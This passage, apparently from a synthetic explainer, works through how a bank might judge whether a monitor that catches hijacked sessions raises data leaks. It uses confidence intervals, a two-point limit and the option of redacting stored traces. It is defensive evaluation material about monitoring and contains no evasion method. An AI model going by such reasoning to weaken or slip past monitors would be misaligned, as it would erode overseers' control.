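If the bank had set a limit of two points, these results would not show that the monitor was acceptable, even though the rise is not statistically significant. With 10,000 attempts and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The monitor would then almost certainly be increasing leaks, but by less than the limit. The bank could accept the extra leaks in return for catching more hijacked sessions, or redact the stored traces after the monitor has read them and run the same test again.
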